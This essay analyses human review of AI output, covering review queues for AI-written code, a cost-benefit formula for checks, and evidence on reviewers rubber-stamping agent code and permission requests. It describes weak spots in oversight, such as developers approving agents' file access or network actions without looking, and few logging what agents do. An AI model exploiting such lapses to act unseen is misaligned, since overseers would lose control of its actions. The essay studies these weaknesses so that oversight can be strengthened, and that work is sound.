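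The company finished work sooner because more changes skipped the slow queue for human comments, so approval times alone would not have shown how slow that queue remained. At the worst point in 2025, one change in ten took longer than about 66 hours from first commit to completion, and that figure then fell. But among changes that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth still took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the volume rose.

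Jellyfish's *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* reports that pull requests rose and completion times fell across more than 700 companies between November 2025 and January 2026. Chen and Stratton, also using Jellyfish data, found that approval slowed after firms adopted agents. Both results can be true, because completion time includes writing the code, which AI shortens, and because Jellyfish's figures track all the companies together rather than comparing those with and without agents. But completion times may also have fallen because reviewers were letting more through. Jellyfish sells tools for measuring the gains from AI, so it benefits when those gains look real and worth tracking.

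At the company He and colleagues studied, less human review did not obviously lower quality. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. If the reviews people stopped doing had been catching many serious faults, one might have expected both figures to worsen.

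Reverts are a narrow measure, though, because engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew to about 2.6 times their earlier level as AI use rose, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general. He and colleagues cannot tell whether those fixes repaired old code or new, and they have no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain. Since most changes by then went through an AI reviewer, the result is more relevant to replacing human reviewers with AI than to removing review altogether.

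*Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*, published in Engineering Enablement, a newsletter from the developer-analytics firm DX, raises the question of whether the gap between code and releases is a lasting limit or a sign that organisations have not yet adapted. At the company He and colleagues studied, adaptation meant that human review stopped limiting how many changes engineers could merge. About 85% of pull requests were still merged, down from 91%. However, the researchers did not measure what the additional code was worth to customers.

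Delays like those in these studies probably occur wherever a few qualified people must approve a growing pile of drafts. The reassuring figures on quality are harder to apply outside software, because software teams record when they undo a change and can repair most faults within days. A publisher or a law firm can measure how long drafts wait, but it rarely has a record of the errors that got through, so it would find it harder to notice that its reviewers had begun approving drafts too easily.

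### Security flaws that wait for a fix

Some queues form because AI finds faults in existing code rather than because it writes new code. When outsiders use AI to search a program for security flaws, its maintainers have to deal with the reports, and a backlog builds up if reports arrive faster than fixes go out.

When AI reports a flaw, a maintainer has to confirm that it is real, judge how dangerous it is, and check that a repair does not break anything else. Someone also has to write the repair and get it to users, which is not review. Adding people to confirm flaws would help little if most confirmed flaws were waiting for a repair.

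A firm with too many pull requests can tell its own agents to open fewer, but maintainers can't control the outsiders who search their code. Delay is also more dangerous for maintainers than for the online shop, whose customers can keep cancelling by telephone until the new button is ready. A security flaw is already in software that people use, and anyone else who finds it can exploit it until those people install a fix.

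## What a human check adds and what it costs

A short formula can roughly estimate whether a particular review was worth doing, which neither queue length nor the number of bug reports shows.

### The value of one check

Compared with using the AI's output unchecked, one check is worth

V = (1 − p) × d × L − p × f × M − c

Here p is the chance that the output is correct. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from a missed error beyond the cost of fixing it in time. The first term is the average loss the check prevents. The second is the average loss the reviewer causes, where the false-override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs she changes or rejects, and M is the loss each time. The cost of the check, c, covers her time and any delay.

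Suppose a building firm uses AI to price small jobs, and an estimator spends $40 of her time checking each quote. She catches 60% of the wrong quotes, each of which would have cost the firm $2,000. She also wrongly changes 1% of the correct quotes, and each of these mistakes costs the firm $500.

| Share of quotes the AI gets right | Loss prevented | Loss from false overrides | Cost of checking | Value of the check |
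|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $120 | $4.50 | $40 | $75.50 |
| 95% | $60 | $4.75 | $40 | $15.25 |
| 99% | $12 | $4.95 | $40 | −$32.95 |

The check is no longer worth doing once the AI is right about 96% of the time. The estimator is as good at finding errors in the last row as in the first, but there are fewer to find, and each quote takes just as long to read. At 90% accuracy, the check is worth doing even if she catches only a quarter of the errors.

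L is an average, and a few very expensive errors can account for most of it. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts graded the work that GPT-5 did worse than a human professional. They most often called it acceptable but weaker, and called about 3% of it catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Suppose that 3% of the building firm's wrong quotes cost $50,000 each and the rest cost $500. The average loss is still about $2,000. If the estimator catches 60% of the ordinary errors but only 20% of the catastrophic ones, her overall detection rate is still 59%, but her check is worth about $15 instead of $75 when the AI is right 90% of the time.

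### As AI takes on larger tasks

If nothing else changes, more accurate AI makes checking less worthwhile. But people also give better AI work in which errors do more harm, and they approve larger pieces of work at once. Epoch AI, a research group, examined 7,524 pull requests that developers merged into the public code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced changes that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated those hours, and people who build a coding agent probably use one more heavily than most.

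A check can become worthwhile again if errors cause larger losses. When the AI is right 99% of the time, the estimator's $40 check breaks even if a missed error costs about $7,500. But bigger outputs usually take longer to read. If L, M and c all grow tenfold, so does V, and a check that lost money now loses ten times as much. A larger loss helps only if it grows faster than the cost of checking. To break even in this example, L has to be about 19 times c when the AI is right 90% of the time, and about 190 times c when it is right 99% of the time. Riskier tasks are more likely to meet that condition than tasks that are merely longer. Ten lines of payment code can do far more damage than a thousand lines of help pages, and take much less time to read.

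Longer tasks can also lower p again. In GDPval, models did best against professionals on tasks of under two hours, and steadily worse as tasks got longer. If AI gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 50 steps of a job right only about 60% of the time. A firm that buys better AI and gives it longer jobs may therefore need as much checking as before. It may also get less from each check, because people tend to look less carefully at a system that is usually right.

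### How much checking is enough

The formula treats the detection rate and the cost of checking as separate, but a reviewer who spends longer usually catches more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking time as a choice. In Lijo's model, finding an error that is there takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/κ)

A reviewer finds less with each extra minute of checking, so they should stop when another minute would save less than a minute of trouble later. In Lijo's example, κ is five minutes, a caught error takes ten minutes to repair, and a missed error results in ten hours of lost time. Checking is then worth starting only if the AI is wrong more than 0.85% of the time, which is κ divided by the extra time lost when an error is missed, or 5/590. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer should check for about 12 minutes,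 falling to less than a minute if it is wrong 1% of the time.

In both cases 0.85% of the outputs still go out with an error, because the reviewer spends less time on the better system. Better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is good enough to leave unchecked. Making errors easier to find would improve both speed and accuracy. The exact result depends on the shape of the detection curve, and it does not hold where a reviewer can check every item on a short list and be certain that nothing is left.

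The rule also requires the reviewer to know how often the AI is wrong. If she thinks a system errs 1% of the time when it really errs 10% of the time, she saves about 12 minutes a task but causes about 46 minutes of trouble later. If she instead thinks the system errs ten times as often as it does, she loses only about seven minutes overall.

Measuring the error rate also takes checking. To be 95% sure that it is below 0.85%, a firm has to check about 350 outputs of the same kind and find no errors. In Lijo's test, one AI model reviewed every line of 20 financial briefs drafted by a smaller model and corrected nothing. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having the larger one write the briefs alone. The smaller model had made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which was enough evidence to skip the review at the stakes Lijo had set, but somebody had to check those briefs to find that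 out. Early checks on a new system are therefore worth more than V, because they also help the firm estimate p.

### What checks do to accuracy

The broadest evidence on people working with AI comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and combine experiments. It pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and expressed each as g, the difference in performance measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of those without it.

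Human-AI synergy means that people and AI together do better than either does alone. The experiments showed no synergy on average. In the 171 comparisons where researchers also tested the AI by itself, people and AI together scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone. The same researchers found a similar pattern in 2024, when they pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that mostly used older, non-generative AI. In those experiments, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone.

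Many of these experiments did not test review of finished output. Vaccaro and colleagues included any experiment in which a person and a generative AI system worked on a task together, so the person might have been asking the AI for ideas or writing alongside it. They also found better results where the two divided the task, which is not review either. The first figure measures the benefit of giving AI to a person, while a firm deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs to know the benefit of adding a person to the AI. The second figure comes closer, but its benchmark is sometimes the person working alone. That benchmark is also slightly too high because it is the better of two noisy scores. Results varied so widely between experiments that neither average is a good forecast for any particular job.

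The 2024 results contain a more useful clue. As Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, summarise them, people and AI together usually beat both when the person was the better performer, and usually fell short of the AI when the AI was better. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that many of those AI systems were simple classifiers. But the formula gives a reason to expect the same pattern from any system. Reviewers turn some wrong outputs into right ones and some right outputs into wrong ones, so a check raises accuracy only if

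(1 − p) × d > p × f

As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on reading mammograms lets us quantify both the benefits and the drawbacks of human review. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The last column of the table applies the radiologists' scores to those 40 mammograms. Following every suggestion would have made 70% of those ratings correct.

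| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct when it was right | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 79.7% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 81.3% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 82.3% | about 71% |

Only the very experienced readers did better than the suggestions, and only slightly. If they treated a system that was right 90% of the time the same way, they would lower its accuracy to about 79%. But accuracy counts a missed tumour and an unnecessary follow-up scan equally, so if a missed tumour is many times worse, a check that lowers accuracy can still prevent more harm than it causes. The suggestions were simulated and unusually bad, so the detection rates may not apply to real systems.

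Reviewers of written medical records seem to catch more. *For the record*, a review of research on software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in one set of notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also found that omissions are harder to notice than mistakes, because nothing on the page is wrong. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 AI drafts and found six omissions and one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. The least experienced of the six physicians left the invented treatment in, and the other five removed it, a detection rate of 83% based on a single error.

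In a randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed complex cases with AMIE, Google's medical AI system. They found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. They usually caught them, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall than those working without it. But the 6.5% figure relies on the cardiologists' own reports, so it may omit hallucinations they missed. The trial did not test AMIE unsupervised, so it provides more direct evidence for giving AI to cardiologists than for the value of their supervision.

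### What the reviewer knows and the AI does not

A reviewer who knows less than the AI has little to check its answers against. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and told them that an AI model was right most of the time. The model, a version of GPT-4, was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, which helped them when the model was wrong but gave them no overall advantage. In a second study, participants could research the AI's answers online, and they became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. The research made the check take longer, and it could make a reviewer feel that she had verified a false answer.

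Earlier experiments had looked more promising. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who questioned a model about difficult topics did better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right when they went beyond one exchange with the model. Part of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. The reviewers contributed knowledge that the model lacked, and Recchia and colleagues expect that advantage to shrink as models learn more.

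The value of a human check will probably shrink faster for general knowledge than for facts about a particular case. A model may know more medicine than a doctor without knowing what dose she gave this patient. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected names, doses and details of tests in notes that AI had drafted from their consultations. In GDPval, GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut its instructions to 42% of their length and removed context such as where to find data in the files. But a firm can also supply missing facts before the work starts, so the value of these corrections partly reflects incomplete instructions.

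People working with an AI can also outperform either alone when neither knows everything. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which students with an AI model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than either the model or students working alone. The students consulted the model as they worked, so they were not simply approving its diagnoses. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' diagnoses. Biased AI answers sharply reduced the gains. The less experienced physicians, who gained the most from the AI, were probably also the least able to tell when it was wrong.

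### How long checking takes

The best-known measurement of how AI affects the time tasks take comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks on large projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster.

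Review accounted for only part of the slowdown. In the analysed screen recordings, programmers with access to AI spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of review. Even without those 11 minutes, the work would have taken longer with AI. The programmers also spent time writing instructions and waiting, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they often reviewed code that they then discarded. They said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge of the project that they had built up over an average of five years.

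Lijo reanalysed METR's data and found that total hours rose by 24% when programmers could use AI. This is higher than METR's figure largely because completion times varied more when AI was allowed, and unusually slow tasks add more to a total than to the typical ratio METR reported. The data are also compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks, since nobody did the same task both with and without it.

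The result no longer describes current AI, and METR has struggled to replace it. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both results are also consistent with a small slowdown. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Those who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task took. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. Self-reports are a poor substitute. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated on average that AI had doubled the value of their work, while METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

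OpenAI's GDPval figures cover 44 occupations and directly compare reviewing a task with doing it. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess an AI version. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes, which makes it 90 times faster than the professional if nobody checks the result. Margondai and colleagues point out that such speed claims leave out the time people spend giving instructions and checking the output.

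Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what happens when a professional reviews each draft and redoes the task if it is not better than a human's. GPT-5's work passed that test 39% of the time, and the average time per task was

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The speed gain falls from 90 times to 1.12 times, or to 1.39 times if the professional keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. The older GPT-4o passed only 12.5% of the time, and reviewing its drafts took longer than working without them. As a rule, trying AI once saves time only if review time, as a percentage of the time the task takes without AI, is lower than the percentage of drafts that pass.

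These estimates are probably too pessimistic about GPT-5, because a draft can be usable without beating a professional's. Graders rated only about 29% of the losing drafts as bad or catastrophic. If the professional redid only those, which make up at most 18% of all drafts, the work would go a little over twice as fast. Later models pass more often, but Lijo calculates that even if every draft passed, reviewing them all would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times. The review times came from people grading other people's tasks, and a manager who had set the task herself might be quicker. The estimates also assume that reviewers catch every bad draft.

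Someone creating something usually knows when it is finished, but a reviewer does not know whether an error exists or where to look for it. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, calls the effort this search takes the "verification burden", as Wilkins reports in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (2026). Lijo's model has a clear stopping point only because it assumes that the reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong and how long errors take to find. Wilkins concludes that the burden cancels out AI's gains at work, but Feigh explains why checking is hard to limit and does not measure how long it takes.

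Surveys have estimated how long people spend making AI usable, although the companies that sponsor them usually sell a remedy. In Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), 6,000 people who work mainly on computers reported saving 11 hours a week with AI and spending 6.4 hours making it usable. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* attributes 2.2 of those hours to supervising output, 1.7 to debugging it and 2.3 to supplying context. Supplying context is mostly part of directing the AI, so review takes roughly four hours. Glean sells software that supplies AI with a company's context, so it has a reason to emphasise how long people spend doing that themselves. Respondents also estimated these hours from memory, and METR's programmers misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points.

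When people don't check AI output, some of the work of fixing it falls on others who never used the AI. Scott, in *The Workslop Crisis*, an article for the business-software company Workday, cites research by Stanford and BetterUp, a coaching company, on AI-generated work that looks finished but is not. About 40% of American workers had encountered it, and each instance took a colleague around two hours to fix. If the sender could have found the problem in 20 minutes, skipping the check saved the sender 20 minutes but lost the firm 100 minutes overall. Sometimes a client finds the problem instead. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, describe how Deloitte Australia apologised for AI-generated errors in a report the government had commissioned for A$440,000.

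Time savings mean little without a count of errors. Lijo illustrates this with an earlier experiment on business consultants, in which one task was chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 finished that task 7 to 12 minutes sooner, but gave the right answer 60% to 71% of the time, compared with 84.5% for those without it. Lijo calculates that using AI was worthwhile for them only if someone could later correct a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

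### Work that has to be redone to be checked

An output's length is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that in scientific research, AI can produce an analysis in moments, while checking it may mean reading the original sources, reproducing a result or running an experiment. The time depends on how new the claim is, what evidence exists, how much the researcher knows and what is at stake. A programmer can run a test in seconds, and an accountant can compare a figure with the filing it came from. But someone given a market forecast may have to build a second forecast to judge the first. Checking then takes as much work as forecasting by hand, so the AI provides a second opinion but saves no labour.

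Comparing the cost of checking with the cost of generation makes the problem look worse than it is. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), AI agents fact-checked false news articles written by other AI models. The cheapest models wrote an article for about a tenth of a cent, and checking it cost more than 20 cents, over a hundred times as much. But 20 cents is little to pay to stop a false article that thousands of people might read. The formula compares the cost of a check with the loss it prevents, not with the cost of the draft. The ratio does matter when someone can send out large numbers of drafts and leave other people to pay for checking them.

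A person's time costs much more. In GDPval, reviewing a task cost an average of $86, compared with $361 for doing it by hand. If AI got such tasks right 99% of the time and the reviewer caught 60% of the errors, an $86 check would pay for itself only if a missed error cost more than about $14,000, or 40 times the price of the whole task. That cost is implausible for many office tasks, but a missed error in a contract or a safety assessment may cost even more.

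Firms can reduce the work of human review by making errors easier to find, or by giving reviewers a reason to skip some outputs. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of regulated firms, measured the second approach. It found that when a tool gave no indication of its confidence, people had to review everything it produced. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, they could review 49% and keep errors within the agreed limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool check its own work as well reduced the share only to 44%, took 2.3 times as long, and was the only arrangement that broke the limit.

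Checking work once, before it spreads, also helps. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), an author structures a scientific argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the reasoning. A clearer argument saves time for all of them. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials in a university course, favours having a tutor check the materials before release over leaving that to the students. If a tutor spends two hours checking a handout for 300 students, the check takes 24 seconds per student, and few students could do it themselves in that time. According to the study, universities should count those hours as part of the tutor's workload, because otherwise the saving depends on unpaid work.

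Checks that take more effort often catch fewer errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more often when its output is harder to corroborate. For such output, c is higher and d is lower in the formula, so a firm may pay the most for reviews in which its reviewers catch the fewest errors.

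## Why reviewers come to approve without looking

The value of a check depends on its detection rate, which can fall without anyone intending it. A rubber stamp is a reviewer who approves work without enough scrutiny to catch the errors the review is meant to catch. Several causes of rubber-stamping grow stronger as AI becomes more accurate or produces more work, so a firm can keep the same review procedure and get less and less from it.

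### When looking seldom pays

Suppose the building firm that checks AI-priced quotes takes $100 off its estimator's bonus for each wrong quote she lets through. She catches 60% of the errors if she reads closely. Close reading saves her an average of $6 a quote when the AI is right 90% of the time, but only 60 cents when it is right 99% of the time. The firm loses $2,000 on each missed error, twenty times as much as she does, so as the AI improves, she may stop reading closely long before the firm would want her to.

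Dell'Acqua models this choice in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A reviewer sees the AI's assessment of a job candidate, which is sometimes clear-cut and sometimes doubtful. She can accept it or spend effort, C, to find out the right answer for certain. If a right decision is worth 1 to her, she should examine a case only when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds C. Better AI gives clear-cut assessments more often, so she accepts more of them unexamined, including some that are wrong.

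The table applies his formulas to a case where half the candidates are good and C is 0.2.

| AI alone is right | Share of cases the reviewer examines | Reviewer and AI together are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 85% | 32% | 95.9% |
| 95% | 9% | 98.2% |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 60% to 75% makes the final decisions worse, and raising it from 75% to 85% leaves them about the same. All the benefit goes to the reviewer, who has less to do. Her choice is reasonable, since she skips a check only when doing it would be worse for her than the error it might prevent. The result is bad for the firm only if an error harms the firm more than it harms her.

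This version assumes that a reviewer who makes an effort is never wrong, so useless AI leads to perfect decisions. Dell'Acqua notes that if reviewers could make mistakes, the curve would look more like a J than a U. Results would dip as the AI improved, then rise until the best AI gave better results than the worst.

He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job that required mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew who was good at maths. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had an AI tool that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The instructions stated how accurate the tool was, and the recruiters practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

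| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Accuracy score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker tool clearly spent longer on each application than those with the 85% tool. It is much less certain that they were more accurate. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance, and the difference in the confidence-weighted score is borderline statistically significant. Recruiters with the 85% tool also took about as long as those with no AI, so the difference in effort came more from the weaker tool making its users work harder than from the better tool making its users less attentive.

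Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the better tool was right 85% of the time by itself, but recruiters' overrides lowered the accuracy of the final decisions to 74%. Even the recruiters whose tool was always right rejected about 15% of its recommendations, although they had been told it was almost never wrong. For a simple prediction task like this one, Collins would remove the recruiters rather than try to make them more attentive.

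Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. Recruiters read in the instructions that the better tool had performed "very well" and the weaker one "well", so they may have responded to the wording rather than the percentages. He is more confident in the finding about time. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that better AI reduces effort, but only weak evidence that it reduces effort enough to worsen the joint result.

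### Attention, first answers and deadlines

Reviewers who try to find errors can still miss them because errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who repeatedly find nothing stop searching sooner.

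Attention also fades during long periods of monitoring. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Margondai and colleagues cite later research on pilots, which found that cockpit automation left manual skills largely intact but increased mind-wandering and weakened the ability to diagnose failures.

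These results may overstate the problem for office work, because someone reviewing a contract, unlike someone watching a dial, can take a break. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were no less accurate in the second half of their session. Those with the weaker tool still took longer than people without AI, but the difference fell from about 12 seconds to 8, perhaps because they had learned what to look for. The session lasted only about an hour, though, so it can't show what happens after six months of approving nearly everything.

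A reviewer may also look carefully and still go wrong because she saw the machine's answer first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own evidence, or to stop looking for evidence. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, inexperienced radiologists were usually wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They could see the image themselves, but the suggestion gave them something to confirm. A bonus might persuade a bored reviewer to look, but it won't necessarily help a reviewer who looks and sees what the machine led her to expect.

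Volume and deadlines make this worse because they reward quick approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, 69% of whom agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to say so.

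Managers can easily see how many items are waiting and how long approval takes, but they cannot see the errors that reviewers miss. Fahn and Gong of the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation argue that important misses eventually show up as rework, client complaints or failed audits. By then the reviewer may have approved hundreds more items in the same way, and perhaps nobody will trace the error back to her.

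### A batch of claims and a court filing

Nominal review has caused trouble outside software. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a procedure at the American health insurer Cigna. A program flagged claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis under the company's rules, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas one minute per claim would have taken about 5,000 hours.

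Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said the procedure sped up payment for routine claims and did not prevent anyone from receiving care. The program applied fairly simple rules and was not a modern AI model, but the doctors were in the same position as anyone who approves a machine's output in bulk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so. By ProPublica's account, Cigna's doctors had the formal power to reverse any denial, but because they approved denials in batches, they had little opportunity to find one worth reversing. The company also expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so few mistakes would have come back to the doctors who made them.

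In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit over an injury on a flight, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over a filing that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Steven Schwartz had done the research, and Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca told the court that he had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases. He skipped that check not because of time pressure but because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

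Looking up the cases would have taken LoDuca a few minutes. The airline's lawyers tried to find them and couldn't. They had a strong reason to check, because every bad citation helped their client. Errors are more likely to be found in a lawsuit, where an opponent is searching for them, than when an insurer denies a claim and the patient simply pays the bill. Neither example can show how often nominal review happens, since people hear mainly about failures that were exposed.

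### Reviewers who approve more as they go

Researchers can use software records to follow the same reviewers over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on public GitHub projects between January and July 2025. The researchers divided each person's reviews into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest.

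| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained comments but no decision. Comparing the two extremes makes the trend look as large as possible. Approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, a smaller change but one very unlikely to be due to chance. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

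Reviewers were not simply approving smaller changes, because the changes did not get shorter. The same projects did not become more lenient in general either, since approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Approval of agents' changes rose over the same period, from 30.7% to about ten percentage points above the June rate for human-written ones. Yu and colleagues compared the two groups of changes as a whole, because only 26 reviewers had enough data to compare how the same person treated both. Human-written changes may also have become harder to approve if people had begun to give simpler jobs to agents.

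Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people stop looking closely after many uneventful reviews. The rival explanation is that reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, because the agents improved as their makers updated all of them during 2025. The fall in comments does little to show which explanation is right, because reviewers often comment to ask for a correction, so better code should lead to fewer comments as well as more approvals. This also weakens the evidence from individual reviewers, among whom those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most.

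A better argument for habituation is that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. If the agents had improved, someone who started reviewing in June should have approved more from the start. But experience and date rise together for every reviewer, and their effects are hard to separate with a median of only 17 reviews each. Reviewers who also set the agent's tasks may have learned to write clearer instructions and avoid jobs it did badly, which would have improved the code they reviewed.

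Distinguishing between these explanations requires measuring how many faulty changes got through, as well as the approval rate. Suppose 20% of an agent's changes are faulty and a reviewer catches 60% of them, so she misses eight faults in every 100 changes. If the agent's fault rate then halves and her detection rate falls to 40%, she misses only six, so it is reasonable for her to check less. If the fault rate falls only to 18%, the same drop in her detection rate means she misses about 11.

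Researchers could ask experts to re-examine a random sample of approved changes without telling them whether each was approved early or late. The share of faulty approvals should have stayed level or fallen over time if trust had risen rationally, but increased if reviewers had stopped looking. Researchers could test this more directly by secretly switching some reviewers back to an older, less reliable version of the agent. Reviewers whose trust followed the quality of the code would become stricter as faults reappeared, while those approving out of habit would carry on approving.

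### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A coding agent also asks permission for actions while it works, such as running a command, reading a file or connecting to an outside service. These actions can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code that is reviewed later.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, how carefully developers reviewed code did little to predict how carefully they reviewed actions. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

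The 61% includes anyone who was lax about even one of the seven types of action in the survey. Across the whole sample, 36% often approved connections to the internet or outside tools without close review, and 21% did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Quick approval of a familiar, harmless command is also reasonable. The results are more worrying for people who had reason to be cautious. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were laxer than others about six of the seven types. Of all developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

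The answers are self-reports from a single survey, so they can't show what causes what. Some developers may watch the agent as it works and treat the permission request as a formality. The causes already described would also produce this pattern, since an agent can ask many times an hour, nearly every request is harmless, and each one interrupts other work. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so most had no record to check for requests they shouldn't have approved.

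Developers who read the lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve, without review, four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the changes gives people something concrete to check. An approval request that listed the files a command would delete might get more attention than one that showed only the command, though the survey didn't test this.

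### How comments can rise and fall at once

Chen and Stratton's study of 655 firms found that comments per change rose by almost 39% after firms adopted coding agents, which seems to contradict the decline on GitHub. Both studies found longer delays, however. On GitHub, the median time from opening a change to reviewing it grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 over a reviewer's history. Yu and colleagues think most of that was time in a queue, so slower review isn't evidence of closer reading in either study.

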